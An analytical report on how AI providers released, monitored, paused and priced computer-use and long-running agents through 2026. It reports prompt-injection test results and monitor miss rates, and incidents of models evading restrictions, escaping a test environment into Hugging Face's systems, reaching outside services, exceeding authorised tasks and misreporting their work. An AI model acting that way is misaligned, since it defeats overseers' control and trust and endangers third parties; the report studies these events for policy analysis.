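Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of the injection scenarios. Prompt instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and training and the other model-level measures brought it down to 23%. These percentages don't measure how likely a user is to encounter an attack or how likely an attack is to do harm. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning, which the monitor caught.

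The final model may do worse against a determined attacker than it did on this test set. OpenAI chose scenarios that older versions had been susceptible to at some point, so it already knew about every attack in the set. The difference between 23% and 20% is only about one scenario in 31, too little to show that the o3 version was more resistant.

The monitor missed one of the 77 attempts. But OpenAI also disclosed that the monitor's recall, the share of attacks it catches, had risen from 79% to 99% in one day after testers found new attacks. It's good that OpenAI can update the monitor so quickly, though the earlier recall, which means missing about one attack in five, is probably a better guide to how well it handles new attacks.

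If 23% of attacks fool the model and the monitor misses 1.3% of those, about 0.3% get past both defences. If the monitor misses 21%, nearly 5% do. These rough estimates assume that the defences fail independently, which they probably don't, because a well-disguised attack may fool both. Confirmations and watch mode would stop some of the remaining attacks if the user is paying attention.

The monitor also raised false alarms, flagging 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If such errors were random, a task with 100 screens would have a 28% chance of at least one unnecessary pause. A person at the keyboard can dismiss the warning in seconds, but an overnight job might wait until morning for someone to do so. In everyday use, most warnings would be false. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack, users would get about 34 false alarms for each genuine one, and some would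 learn to dismiss them all.

### Terms in late 2026

Computer use left beta on Anthropic's own API on 19 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, so customers no longer have to opt in with a special header on each request. The supported models included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and in November Anthropic added their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Mythos 5.2, at the top of its range, Anthropic restricts access to the model rather than to computer use. Only organisations that pass one of its verification programmes can use the model, and they get computer use along with everything else.

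Customers must tell their end users about the risks and get their consent. AWS asks the same of developers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic still limits the model's ability to create accounts and post on social platforms, much as it did in the weeks before the 2024 election. It also tells customers not to use the tool without human oversight on sensitive user information or on work that requires perfect precision.

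That advice is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic now markets computer use. Its *Build production agents with computer use* gives the example of an agent that files insurance claims through an insurer's website, and announces that the feature is eligible for work covered by US health-privacy law. People may well check the claims before or after the agent submits them, but the example doesn't include that step.

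The August release added a second tool for work inside web pages. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* explains that the tool reads a page's structure as well as screenshots, and that the customer's application runs it. Claude Code, whose harness Anthropic owns, also has computer use. Its agent works on the user's real desktop, in applications the user has approved, and the user can stop it at any time by pressing Escape. This is less restrictive than running the agent on an isolated machine, which Anthropic recommends to developers.

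OpenAI now includes computer use in its general models. GPT-6 Astra, which the company called its most capable model, supported computer use when it was released in the API on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. OpenAI checks some of Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. These checks run while the agent is working, so a purchase could go through before the conversation is stopped.

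In early 2025, OpenAI's main protection against a wrong action was a person clicking a button to approve it. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added a browser, run on its own servers, to its Agents API. The builder's application handles sign-in and approves access to websites, with or without a person involved. A month later, OpenAI introduced automatic review for eligible projects, in which another model approves or denies supported tool and permission requests.

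### How the argument fared on later models

Anthropic was right that computer use would soon reach more dangerous models. It released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, and by that September it listed computer use for all its Claude 4 models. Anthropic had seven months between the start of the beta and the release of Opus 4 to practise on Level 2 models.

Anthropic made progress on prompt injection but didn't solve it. By September 2025 it was running the screenshot classifiers. In November 2026 its documentation still warned that Claude sometimes follows commands on web pages or in images, even when they conflict with the customer's instructions. The original argument justified an early start but didn't include a standard for how safe the feature had to be before it went into the next model. A company could use the same reasoning to release every version, even if it had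 learned little from the previous one.

OpenAI's tests of Operator mostly support the premise that computer use gives a model new access more than new skill. Operator succeeded at only 1% of tasks that might help someone automate work on biological threats, partly because it misread long DNA sequences on the screen. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o in the original version of the test. But with detailed prompts and the access key it needed, Operator set up one kind of server in 80% of attempts, while GPT-4o had managed 18% without such prompts.

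Operator did best at navigating websites. It reached a DNA supplier's upload page in all ten attempts, and it completed registration and payment for renting a powerful computer in 60% of attempts, or 80% with detailed prompts. This access matters little unless the model can also design something dangerous, so the premise that made the 2024 release look safe is also a reason for more caution with later models.

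Withholding computer use from those models would still leave them much of their autonomy. A model that can write code and run commands doesn't need a graphical interface to attack a server, and in OpenAI's tests, using one was often the worse option for technical work. The restriction would mainly affect tasks in software made for people, such as booking systems and insurance portals.

### Safety, immaturity and cost

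The companies gave safety reasons for only some of their restrictions. OpenAI said it was cautious with the API partly because of new routes of attack, and that it started Operator with few users to allow close monitoring. Anthropic cited spam, misinformation and fraud when it introduced its classifiers. The limits on social media accounts fit the same concerns.

Other limits look more like signs of an unfinished product. OpenAI rated its preview model slow, and a small context window does little to prevent harm because developers can discard old screenshots. The spending tiers are harder to interpret, and OpenAI's model page gives no reason for them. They keep out people who open an account to commit fraud, but they also limit demand on scarce computing capacity and favour customers who can cope with a preview.

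OpenAI kept the API version on GPT-4o, although it found that the o3 version was slightly more likely to ask for confirmation, no more susceptible to injection, and better at refusing harmful tasks. Injection risk therefore doesn't explain the decision well. OpenAI may have worried about what developers would do with a more capable model, or it may have lacked the computing capacity to serve them, and what it published is consistent with either explanation.

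Cost is a plausible reason for limiting the feature, even without any safety concern. Suppose an agent takes 20 screenshots to buy the £64 train ticket, at 1,500 tokens each, and every request includes all the earlier screenshots. The tool's definition adds about 4,500 tokens to each request. The purchase would use around 400,000 input tokens and cost about $1.60 at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million, before any discount for repeated text. The version with two functions might use 3,000 tokens, which would cost about one cent.

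Anthropic's August 2026 announcement was mostly about speed and cost. One customer said its longest claims workflow had fallen from 32 minutes to 13 and costs per task were down by about 30%. Anthropic chose that testimonial, so other customers may have gained less. Anthropic didn't claim in the announcement that prompt injection had become rare enough to end the beta.

### The case for waiting

Computer use can put people at risk who had no say in its release and never agreed to the terms of a beta. If a hijacked agent forwards a customer's correspondence, it also exposes the people who wrote to that customer. Anthropic could have waited until the success rate of prompt injection attacks in closed tests was acceptable, and published that rate before opening the feature to developers.

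Closed tests can teach a company a lot, but they can also miss serious problems. OpenAI's external testers, from 20 countries, found weaknesses that led to new safeguards before Operator was released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that they may have missed the worst cases, because it had told them to avoid causing real harm and some worked with mock websites and emails. Real users also bring tasks that testers wouldn't think of, and real attackers have money to gain.

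Waiting also has less value if a rival is about to release the same feature. OpenAI released Operator only three months after Anthropic's beta, probably too soon to have built it in response. If Anthropic alone had waited, the feature might have reached the market only three months later.

A better alternative was to release the feature early in a product that keeps a person present, and to delay the API version until the safeguards no longer depended on that person. OpenAI came close to this in 2025. Developers would have gone without some useful automation, and OpenAI would have learned less about whole-desktop use. But Anthropic would still have gained much of the experience it wanted while exposing fewer people to unattended agents. Its argument justifies early testing with real users, but it doesn't justify including every developer with an API key.

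## How were long-running and background agents released, and when were they held back?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI put few limits on who could buy hosting for long agent tasks. The strictest limits applied inside OpenAI, which several times stopped its staff from using models it had not yet released to customers. Those pauses show that a provider can halt use of a model when it controls both the model and the machines it runs on. They are weaker evidence that it could do the same once customers depend on the model.

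### What hosting adds to a long task

Suppose the company that books travel for 300 employees starts its weekly run on Friday evening. If the company runs the agent loop in its own software, it needs a machine that stays on all night and somewhere to save partial results. It also needs a safe place to run any code the model writes, and a way to shorten the record of the run before it outgrows the context window. A provider can take over some or all of this work.

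OpenAI's background mode takes over the least, since it only keeps a single response running on OpenAI's servers. A customer can also stream the output, receiving it in numbered pieces. If the connection drops after piece 42, the customer's software can reconnect and get everything after that piece. Reconnecting this way requires streaming to be on from the start, and the first words take longer to arrive than in an ordinary request.

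An agent often needs more than one response, because a response ends whenever the model calls one of the travel company's own functions. Background mode protects a long stretch of the model's work from a dropped connection, but the company still needs its own loop to continue the task after each call.

Anthropic also hosts the loop in Claude Managed Agents, which it opened as a public beta on 8 April 2026. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a ready-made harness for long-running and asynchronous work. The customer defines an agent and its environment, then starts a session. Customers can host the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, but Anthropic keeps the session record either way.

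Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists what an agent needs besides a good prompt: somewhere to run its code, credentials to reach the customer's data, sessions that people can inspect, and infrastructure that grows with use. One customer quoted in the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, said it finished its integration in weeks instead of months. Notion, which makes software for documents and teamwork, said its users could now delegate open-ended tasks, from coding to making slides. Anthropic selected both testimonials, but the time saving is plausible because sandboxes and credential storage take a lot of work to build safely.

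Hosting also makes it easier to run several agents at once. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced an "ultra" setting for GPT-5.6 Sol that coordinates several agents working in parallel. Anthropic added a similar feature to Managed Agents. At three minutes per booking, one agent needs 15 hours to make the 300 bookings and ten agents need 90 minutes, but an employee who could perhaps read along with one agent could not keep up with ten.

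Anthropic also added a feature to Managed Agents called outcomes, which scores an agent's work against a rubric. Customers can choose to receive only the work that passes, so they no longer need a person to judge each draft, whereas background execution only removes the need for someone to stay connected. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of Wisedocs, which uses outcomes to check document reviews against its own guidelines and now completes them 50% faster. Anthropic doesn't report how often a person would have disagreed with the scores.

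### Access, time limits and storage in late 2026

Customers could get both products without special approval. In November 2026, OpenAI's guide to background mode used GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, in its examples. Managed Agents was still in beta, but customers only had to add a header to each request to use it. Anthropic offered it with all its Claude models through its own API, its platform on AWS and a service it manages on Google Cloud. Customers had to request access to one newer feature, dreaming, which Anthropic kept in research preview.

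OpenAI's guide gives no maximum run time for a background response. It mentions tasks that take several minutes, and some of its sample code sets the customer's software to wait up to 30 minutes because the usual 10 might be too short. These waiting times don't restrict autonomous use, because customers can change them.

Background mode has no built-in approval step. Developers can add one to their own functions, but tools that the provider runs have one only if the provider builds it in. OpenAI's Agents API has such a step, but since October 2026 eligible projects have been able to let another model make the approval decision.

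The two companies differ most on storage. OpenAI's *Your data* distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to enforce its policies, from application state, which some features need to finish a task. Customers with zero data retention can use background mode, which stores data for up to ten minutes. This limit suits customers who collect results automatically better than those who collect them by hand. If an overnight job ends at 3 a.m., a program can collect the result immediately, but an employee who arrives at 9 a.m. would find it gone.

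Managed Agents isn't available with zero data retention. Anthropic keeps each session's transcript until the customer deletes it, so a bank or hospital that requires zero retention has to run its own agent loop. The restriction affects hosted agents but not ordinary requests, as a differential lever should. But Anthropic says it restricts the feature because it needs to store sessions, and a customer with competent engineers can run the loop elsewhere.

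Stored sessions also make autonomous work easier to monitor. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, but it receives a managed session as one complete record. This gives a provider a safety reason to offer hosting widely, because without it some customers would run the same agents on their own machines, where the provider would see less. But hosting also brings in customers who would never have built an overnight agent themselves. Neither company has published figures showing which effect is larger.

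### The long-horizon model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, then paused access because of the model's behavior.

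The trouble came from the model's persistence when it reached a restriction. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, and in one case it got past the restriction after about an hour. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. Some individual steps also looked acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence, a problem Kaptein and colleagues had described in theory.

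OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done, and it built a monitor that follows the whole run instead of judging one action at a time. If the monitor detects signs that the model is evading a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

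Unlike Operator's watch mode, the new monitor still lets the restored model work alone until something looks wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is normally an observer and becomes an approver when the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI said the first version was deliberately cautious and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. OpenAI didn't publish the number of replays, the detection rate or the false alarm rate. The model may not have misbehaved the same way in each replay, because its output is partly random and the reconstructions were imperfect. One missed action would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop, but the command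 timed out, so the low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI didn't publish the date the pause began. It said it had begun to restore access several weeks before the July post and had seen no serious evasion since. The pause affected the staff who had been using the model, but not paying customers, who had never had access to it.

### The pauses from July to October 2026

Later in July, OpenAI acted on a larger scale after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other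 work could resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. On 18 August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, and many workloads involving the forthcoming Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. GPT-6 Astra reached the API on 3 September.

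OpenAI expanded its monitoring during this period. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

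Only a company that runs the model can inspect the model's internal activity in this way. OpenAI could in principle do the same for customers' agents, even when the customer owns the harness, because OpenAI still runs the model. But the customer's staff, rather than OpenAI's, would usually know whether an unexpected action was legitimate.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The alert was fast enough to meet the target OpenAI had set in August. But if it was in the highest-priority category, the people who received it took much longer to stop the run than the 30-minute rule called for.

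IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. An Associated Press story published by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead said the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. The two accounts needn't conflict, because OpenAI was dealing with both matters in the same week. The AP story called it the second pause in development in three months. With the July restrictions on research clusters and the pause of the long-horizon model, OpenAI had stopped some form of internal work at least four times that year.

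During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the research environments. They found weaknesses in open-source software and in services OpenAI had misconfigured. OpenAI fixed these and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down. Training and internal inference resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days appear to be counted from the incident itself. If the wider pause began only when OpenAI announced it on 25 September, most of the affected work stopped for about six days.

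In late October, OpenAI said it would train frontier models without internet access until it had adequate safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's testing agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. Training offline might eventually make new models somewhat worse at using live websites, since models learn tool use through practice. But OpenAI could train them on stored or simulated pages, so the effect on customers may be small.

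### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking for further instructions. Mint reports that this wasn't the model involved in the incident of 20 September.

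OpenAI had designed the model to handle harder tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between reducing "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and keeping the model within its authority. The long-horizon model had presented much the same trade-off. Persistence makes an agent useful when it works unsupervised but also more likely to exceed a limit.

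Exceeding an authorised task matters most when a model runs unattended. If GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to upgrade a traveller to first class, a person approving each purchase would probably have refused, but in an unattended run nobody would have been there to refuse. OpenAI might therefore have released the model only for conversation, or only in a product that required approval for each action. Approval protects less well against inaccurate reports, because the person approving relies on the model's description of what it has already done. This gives OpenAI a reason to withhold the model from these limited uses too.

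Withholding a whole model can still reduce autonomous use more than assistance if the model would have increased autonomous use more. As a hypothetical example, suppose that customers run 1,000 autonomous tasks and 1,000 human-paced ones, and that GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised these to 1,300 and 1,100. Compared with releasing the model, withholding it removes 23% of autonomous tasks (g = 0.23) and 9% of human-paced ones (a = 0.09). The net shift is +0.14 before any recovery, and it stays positive until customers recover about 60% of the lost autonomous use. A provider could therefore favour assistance without identifying which customers are present at their screens.

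Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users, and that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. That standard directly concerns autonomous behaviour. Outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without another strong model to sell.

### Who lost access

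OpenAI's decisions in 2026 affected staff and prospective users.

| What OpenAI withheld | Who went without it | For how long | What ended it, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-horizon model | Staff with limited access | Unpublished; access returned some weeks before 20 July | New tests, further training and a monitor |
| Code execution and internet-capable tools in research clusters | Researchers | From July; some work still paused on 18 August | Case-by-case approval under stricter security |
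| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Research teams | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Research teams | Up to 11 days, until 1 October | Security testing, repairs and better shutdown systems |
| Internet access during frontier training | Research teams | Still in force in late October | Adequate safeguards |
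| GPT-6.1 Astra | Future users of ChatGPT and Codex | Open-ended when announced | Better results on scope and honest reporting |

There is good evidence that OpenAI's customer products continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued in August. On 10 September, OpenAI (2026) made a voice model generally available. The model can keep talking while another model or agent works with tools. On 29 September, OpenAI added the hosted browser to its Agents API, giving customers a new tool for autonomous work. This was during the pause on its most capable models, when its researchers were waiting to use tools again.

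IANS's report of the September pause doesn't mention customers' access, and in the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI describes what it restarted as "internal inference". This wording and the browser release suggest that customers kept the tool use they already had, though there may have been smaller changes, such as slower service or lower limits for some accounts.

OpenAI had a sound reason to treat the two groups differently. The models in the Hugging Face incident had been running without their usual safeguards, and models still in training can behave in untested ways. Released models have at least been tested before release. But OpenAI earns money from released models, and pausing them would have disappointed paying customers. Both considerations favour the same decision, so we can't tell from the pauses how much weight OpenAI gave to each.

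Restricting an unreleased model is comparatively easy because no customer has built a product on it and staff can't take their work to another supplier. The restriction mainly affects the company itself, by delaying research and requiring more computing. By contrast, if OpenAI had stopped tool use on GPT-6 Astra for 11 days, the travel company might have missed a weekly run, and its engineers would have had good reason to connect a competitor's model before the next run.

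None of these cases measures that response. To estimate g, s and a for a released model, someone would need to compare customers' autonomous and human-paced use before and after OpenAI withdrew a feature such as background mode, and follow the customers who moved elsewhere. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops. If a future pause includes models already on sale and OpenAI publishes the usage records, they would provide some of this evidence, but they wouldn't show what former customers did on other companies' models.

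## How do prices and quotas separate human-paced from automated use?

Pricing a feature leaves it available and lets customers decide whether a task is worth the money, whereas OpenAI's pause of its own models stopped the work. Providers sell agents mainly through flat monthly subscriptions to their own applications and through API access billed by the token. In 2026, Anthropic repeatedly tried to move automated use from its subscriptions to API pricing.

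### Plans and quotas

Anthropic's Pro plan cost $20 a month in April 2026. Max costs $100 and includes five times as much use, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Both plans have a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. The higher Ultra plan has ten times Pro's weekly allowance and no five-hour limit for verified accounts, according to Anthropic's November 2026 price list.

The five-hour limit mostly affects people who work intensively. A developer who works from nine to five can use only two of these periods a day, while an agent that runs day and night can use nearly five. The weekly limit restrains round-the-clock use more, but it also stops a person who uses up the allowance by hand.

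Subscribers who turn on usage credits can keep working past either limit at standard API rates, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. They can cap their monthly spending or set it to unlimited, and they can have the balance topped up automatically. With unlimited spending and automatic top-ups, an overnight job that reaches a limit keeps running and adds to the subscriber's bill.

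API customers pay for every token, within their rate limits. So do many large companies that use Anthropic's own applications, because Anthropic bills all use on its current usage-based Enterprise plans at API rates. Those companies never had a flat allowance to use for agents, so the dispute over subscriptions mostly concerned individuals and small teams.

### What a loop costs

An agent loop is expensive because each request normally includes everything that came before it. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Over n steps, the model processes 10,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it accounts for most of the input in long runs.

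The table uses Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, with output at $20 per million.

| Steps | Input tokens processed | Output tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 5,000 | $0.86 | $0.30 |
| 100 | 10,900,000 | 50,000 | $44.60 | $6.32 |

With caching, the provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. When Anthropic introduced caching in 2024, it charged 25% more than the normal input price to store text and 10% of the normal price to read it back. The last column assumes that those ratios apply to Opus 5.5 and that the earlier text is still stored for every request. Under those assumptions, the 100-step run costs $1.04 to store 208,000 tokens, $4.28 to read back about 10.7 million, and another dollar for output.

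A chat also re-sends its history, but it usually contains less text. Without caching, a chat that starts with 1,000 tokens and has ten short questions that each add 500 tokens, 300 of them in the answer, would cost about 19 cents. People type less than a tool returns from a file or web page, and they tire well before a hundred rounds.

Under token pricing, the price of a task depends on the amount of text and the number of rounds, not on whether anyone is supervising. A developer who approves every step of a 100-step task pays at least as much as one who leaves it to run unattended. Token prices therefore restrict long tasks, and they restrict autonomous use only to the extent that unattended tasks are longer.

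### Discounts for work that can wait

Some standard prices favour unattended work. Anthropic's listed cache prices are for text stored for five minutes. An automatic loop sends its next request within seconds, so it nearly always gets the discount for reusing stored text. If a user takes six minutes to read each step, the stored text expires and the user pays to store all of it again with the next request. The ten-step task would then cost $1.05 instead of 30 cents. That user would do better to turn caching off and pay 86 cents, or to use the extended caching Anthropic also sells.

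Anthropic also charges twice the standard price for fast mode on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The extra speed is worth most to someone waiting at a screen and little to a company whose job can run overnight.

Batch processing trades speed for a lower price. When OpenAI and Anthropic introduced it in 2024, each charged half the usual price for requests that could wait up to 24 hours. This suits a company that wants a model to sort 10,000 letters with no one reading along. It works poorly for agents because each step depends on the result of the one before. If every step took the full 24 hours, a 100-step loop would take 100 days.

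Fees for hosted tools usually add little to the cost of a task. Anthropic charged $10 per 1,000 searches when it brought web search to its API in 2025, so ten searches would add ten cents to the 100-step task. An hourly fee for a hosted session could make human-paced use cost more than automated use if the provider charged for the time an agent spends waiting for a person to answer.

Providers discount work that is cheaper for them to run, such as work that can wait or that repeats earlier text. These discounts don't look like an attempt to encourage autonomy, but a provider that wanted its prices to favour assistance would have to offset several of them.

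### How Anthropic cut off outside harnesses

Flat subscriptions offered a way around token prices. Subscribers log in to Claude Code with their chat application account, and some independent harnesses imitated Claude Code to use that login. Anthropic began blocking these harnesses in January 2026. Users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with several providers' models, started to get errors, and in March the project removed its built-in support for Anthropic logins.

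Anthropic then put the rule in writing, though not clearly. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic officially bans using subscription authentication for third-party Claude use* reported in February that the company had updated its documentation to forbid subscription logins in any outside product, including those built with its own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. After developers protested, Anthropic said nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*.

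The largest change came on 4 April, when Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw. This open-source harness gives a model lasting memory and tools, and lets its owner send it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), Anthropic planned to extend the restriction to all outside harnesses within weeks. Subscribers could still run OpenClaw on Claude by paying separately, through what Anthropic then called extra usage or with an API key. To soften the change, Anthropic gave them a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and discounted bundles of extra usage by up to 30%.

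Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed harness and then moving to "lock out open source". He and an investor, Dave Morin, had tried to negotiate but say they got only a week's delay.

### The separate credit for programmatic use

In May, Anthropic proposed a broader division. From 15 June, subscribers would have a separate monthly credit for programmatic use, meaning use through software instead of directly by a person. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* lists what would count: the Agent SDK, outside applications built on it, automated jobs on GitHub, and `claude -p`, which lets a script run Claude Code without an interactive session. Pro subscribers would get $20 a month, and Max subscribers would get $100 or $200, depending on their plan.

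The credit would have paid for much less usage than the plans did, because Anthropic would have charged full API rates against it. At the prices in the table, a $20 credit would have bought three 100-step tasks a month with caching, or less than one without it. A $200 credit would have bought 31 with caching or four without. Once the credit ran out, automated work would have stopped unless the subscriber had agreed to pay more, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. The proposal was still better for OpenClaw's users than the situation in April, when they had no allowance at all.

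Anthropic never put the division into effect. It paused the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to start, and the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps continued to draw on subscription limits, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

Under the current rule, set out in an update on 7 October, subscribers who sign in with their plan still use their ordinary limits for the Agent SDK and `claude -p`. Higher plans, but not Pro, now also include API credits worth $100 a month on Max, $200 on Ultra and up to $500 on Team. Customers can spend these on Managed Agents or on their own agents if they use an API key, but not in the Claude apps or in ordinary Claude Code sessions. Anthropic kept the proposal's allowance for automated use and dropped the restriction that came with it, so a Max subscriber can run more automated work for the same money than before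 the proposal.

The rule for outside tools is less definite. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* says the company prefers that these tools use API keys. Anthropic may let subscribers use "certain third-party tools" with their plan login, but it reserves the right to charge usage credits for them and prohibits tools that misreport their identity. The rule doesn't name any tools, so anyone who runs OpenClaw on a subscription depends on Anthropic's discretion.

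### Whose software, or whose attention?

Both the April rule and the May proposal classified use mainly by the software that sent the request. Under the proposal, a developer who used Claude Code in the Zed code editor would have spent the new credit when working through Zed's own interface. Running Anthropic's official program in a terminal inside Zed would have counted against the ordinary plan (Zed, 2026). The developer could read and approve every edit in either case.

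Anthropic's own plans include a good deal of autonomous use. Cowork, its agent for office work, has offered scheduled tasks since February, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). In March, 12 days before the OpenClaw restriction, Anthropic let Pro and Max subscribers have Claude operate their computers while they were away. Since July, Cowork has been able to run on Anthropic's servers, so it can keep working with the user's laptop closed and run scheduled tasks with no device online.

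The table compares six kinds of use under the April rule and the May proposal.

| Use | Does a person direct each step? | From 4 April | Proposed for 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal, with every edit approved | Yes | Plan | Plan |
| Claude Code in a terminal, with approval switched off | No | Plan | Plan |
| Claude Code through Zed's interface, with every edit approved | Yes | Plan | Credit at API rates |
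| A nightly script that runs `claude -p` | No | Plan | Credit at API rates |
| A scheduled task in Cowork | No | Plan | Plan |
| OpenClaw answering messages by itself | No | Extra payment | Credit at API rates |

The May proposal came closer to separating human-paced from autonomous use, because it also covered Anthropic's own command for scripts. It would still have misclassified three of the six cases. The developer in Zed would have paid API rates, while the unattended terminal session and the scheduled task would have stayed on the plan. Anthropic could have drawn the distinction more accurately within its own products, where it knows whether a user has switched approval off and whether a timer started the task, but it chose to count all Cowork use as interactive.

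### Capacity, cost and competition

Anthropic presented the April change as a matter of capacity rather than safety. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the subscriptions weren't built for the way people used these tools, and that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". As Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* argues, a flat price works only if most subscribers use a small part of what they pay for, and agents broke that assumption.

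Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. The Next Web reported that one OpenClaw instance running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices, and that more than 135,000 instances were running. That range can apply only to the very heaviest users, because 135,000 instances using even $1,000 each would total $135 million a day. According to the same article, heavy users would pay more than five times as much at API prices as they do by subscription, or over $1,000 a month for usage on a $200 plan. Zed estimated 15 to 30 times as much, or $3,000 to $6,000 a month on that plan. Even the lowest estimate gives a company short of computing capacity good reason to act.

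Cost alone doesn't explain why Anthropic treats its own software differently from other developers' software, since an agent in Claude Code also uses capacity. One possible explanation is caching. A harness that changes the opening of its prompt between steps can't reuse the stored text, which makes the 100-step task in the earlier example seven times as expensive. Anthropic can design its own harness to avoid this, but it can't make other developers do the same. Anthropic pays for their inefficiency under a flat subscription, while developers pay for it themselves when they use an API key.

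Competition is another explanation. Steinberger had announced in February that he was joining OpenAI, and The Next Web noted the timing. But Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses in January, so his move can't have prompted the policy, though it may have affected how Anthropic handled OpenClaw in April. A broader commercial motive fits the whole sequence better. Customers who work in Claude Code and Cowork are harder for a competitor to win than customers who can change models in a settings menu.

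### Google and OpenAI

Google also tightened a flat plan for agents, but it used a quota inside its own product. Antigravity, Google's programming environment for coding agents, offers Claude models as well as Google's. Users in a thread on Google's developer forum, *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, noticed that their access to Claude no longer refreshed every five hours. After they complained, the description of the top plan changed from "No weekly rate limit" to "Highest weekly rate limits". A weekly limit affects heavy users whether they run one agent by hand or several unattended, and it doesn't single out people who prefer another company's editor.

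OpenAI was more welcoming to OpenClaw, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for the project when Steinberger joined the company. The website Noqta reported in April that OpenAI and several Chinese companies still supported the harness, though it gave no details of their terms. Zed suggested OpenAI's Codex to its users as one alternative, and noted that several of the agents it listed still had subscriptions that subsidised heavy use. A company with spare capacity or an interest in winning developers has little reason to copy Anthropic's restriction.

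### Is price a differential lever?

The OpenClaw decision probably reduced hobbyists' autonomous use of Claude, at least for a time. OpenClaw's main attraction is that it works without supervision, and some users said their costs would rise 10 to 50 times. Anthropic hasn't published usage figures from before and after 4 April, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

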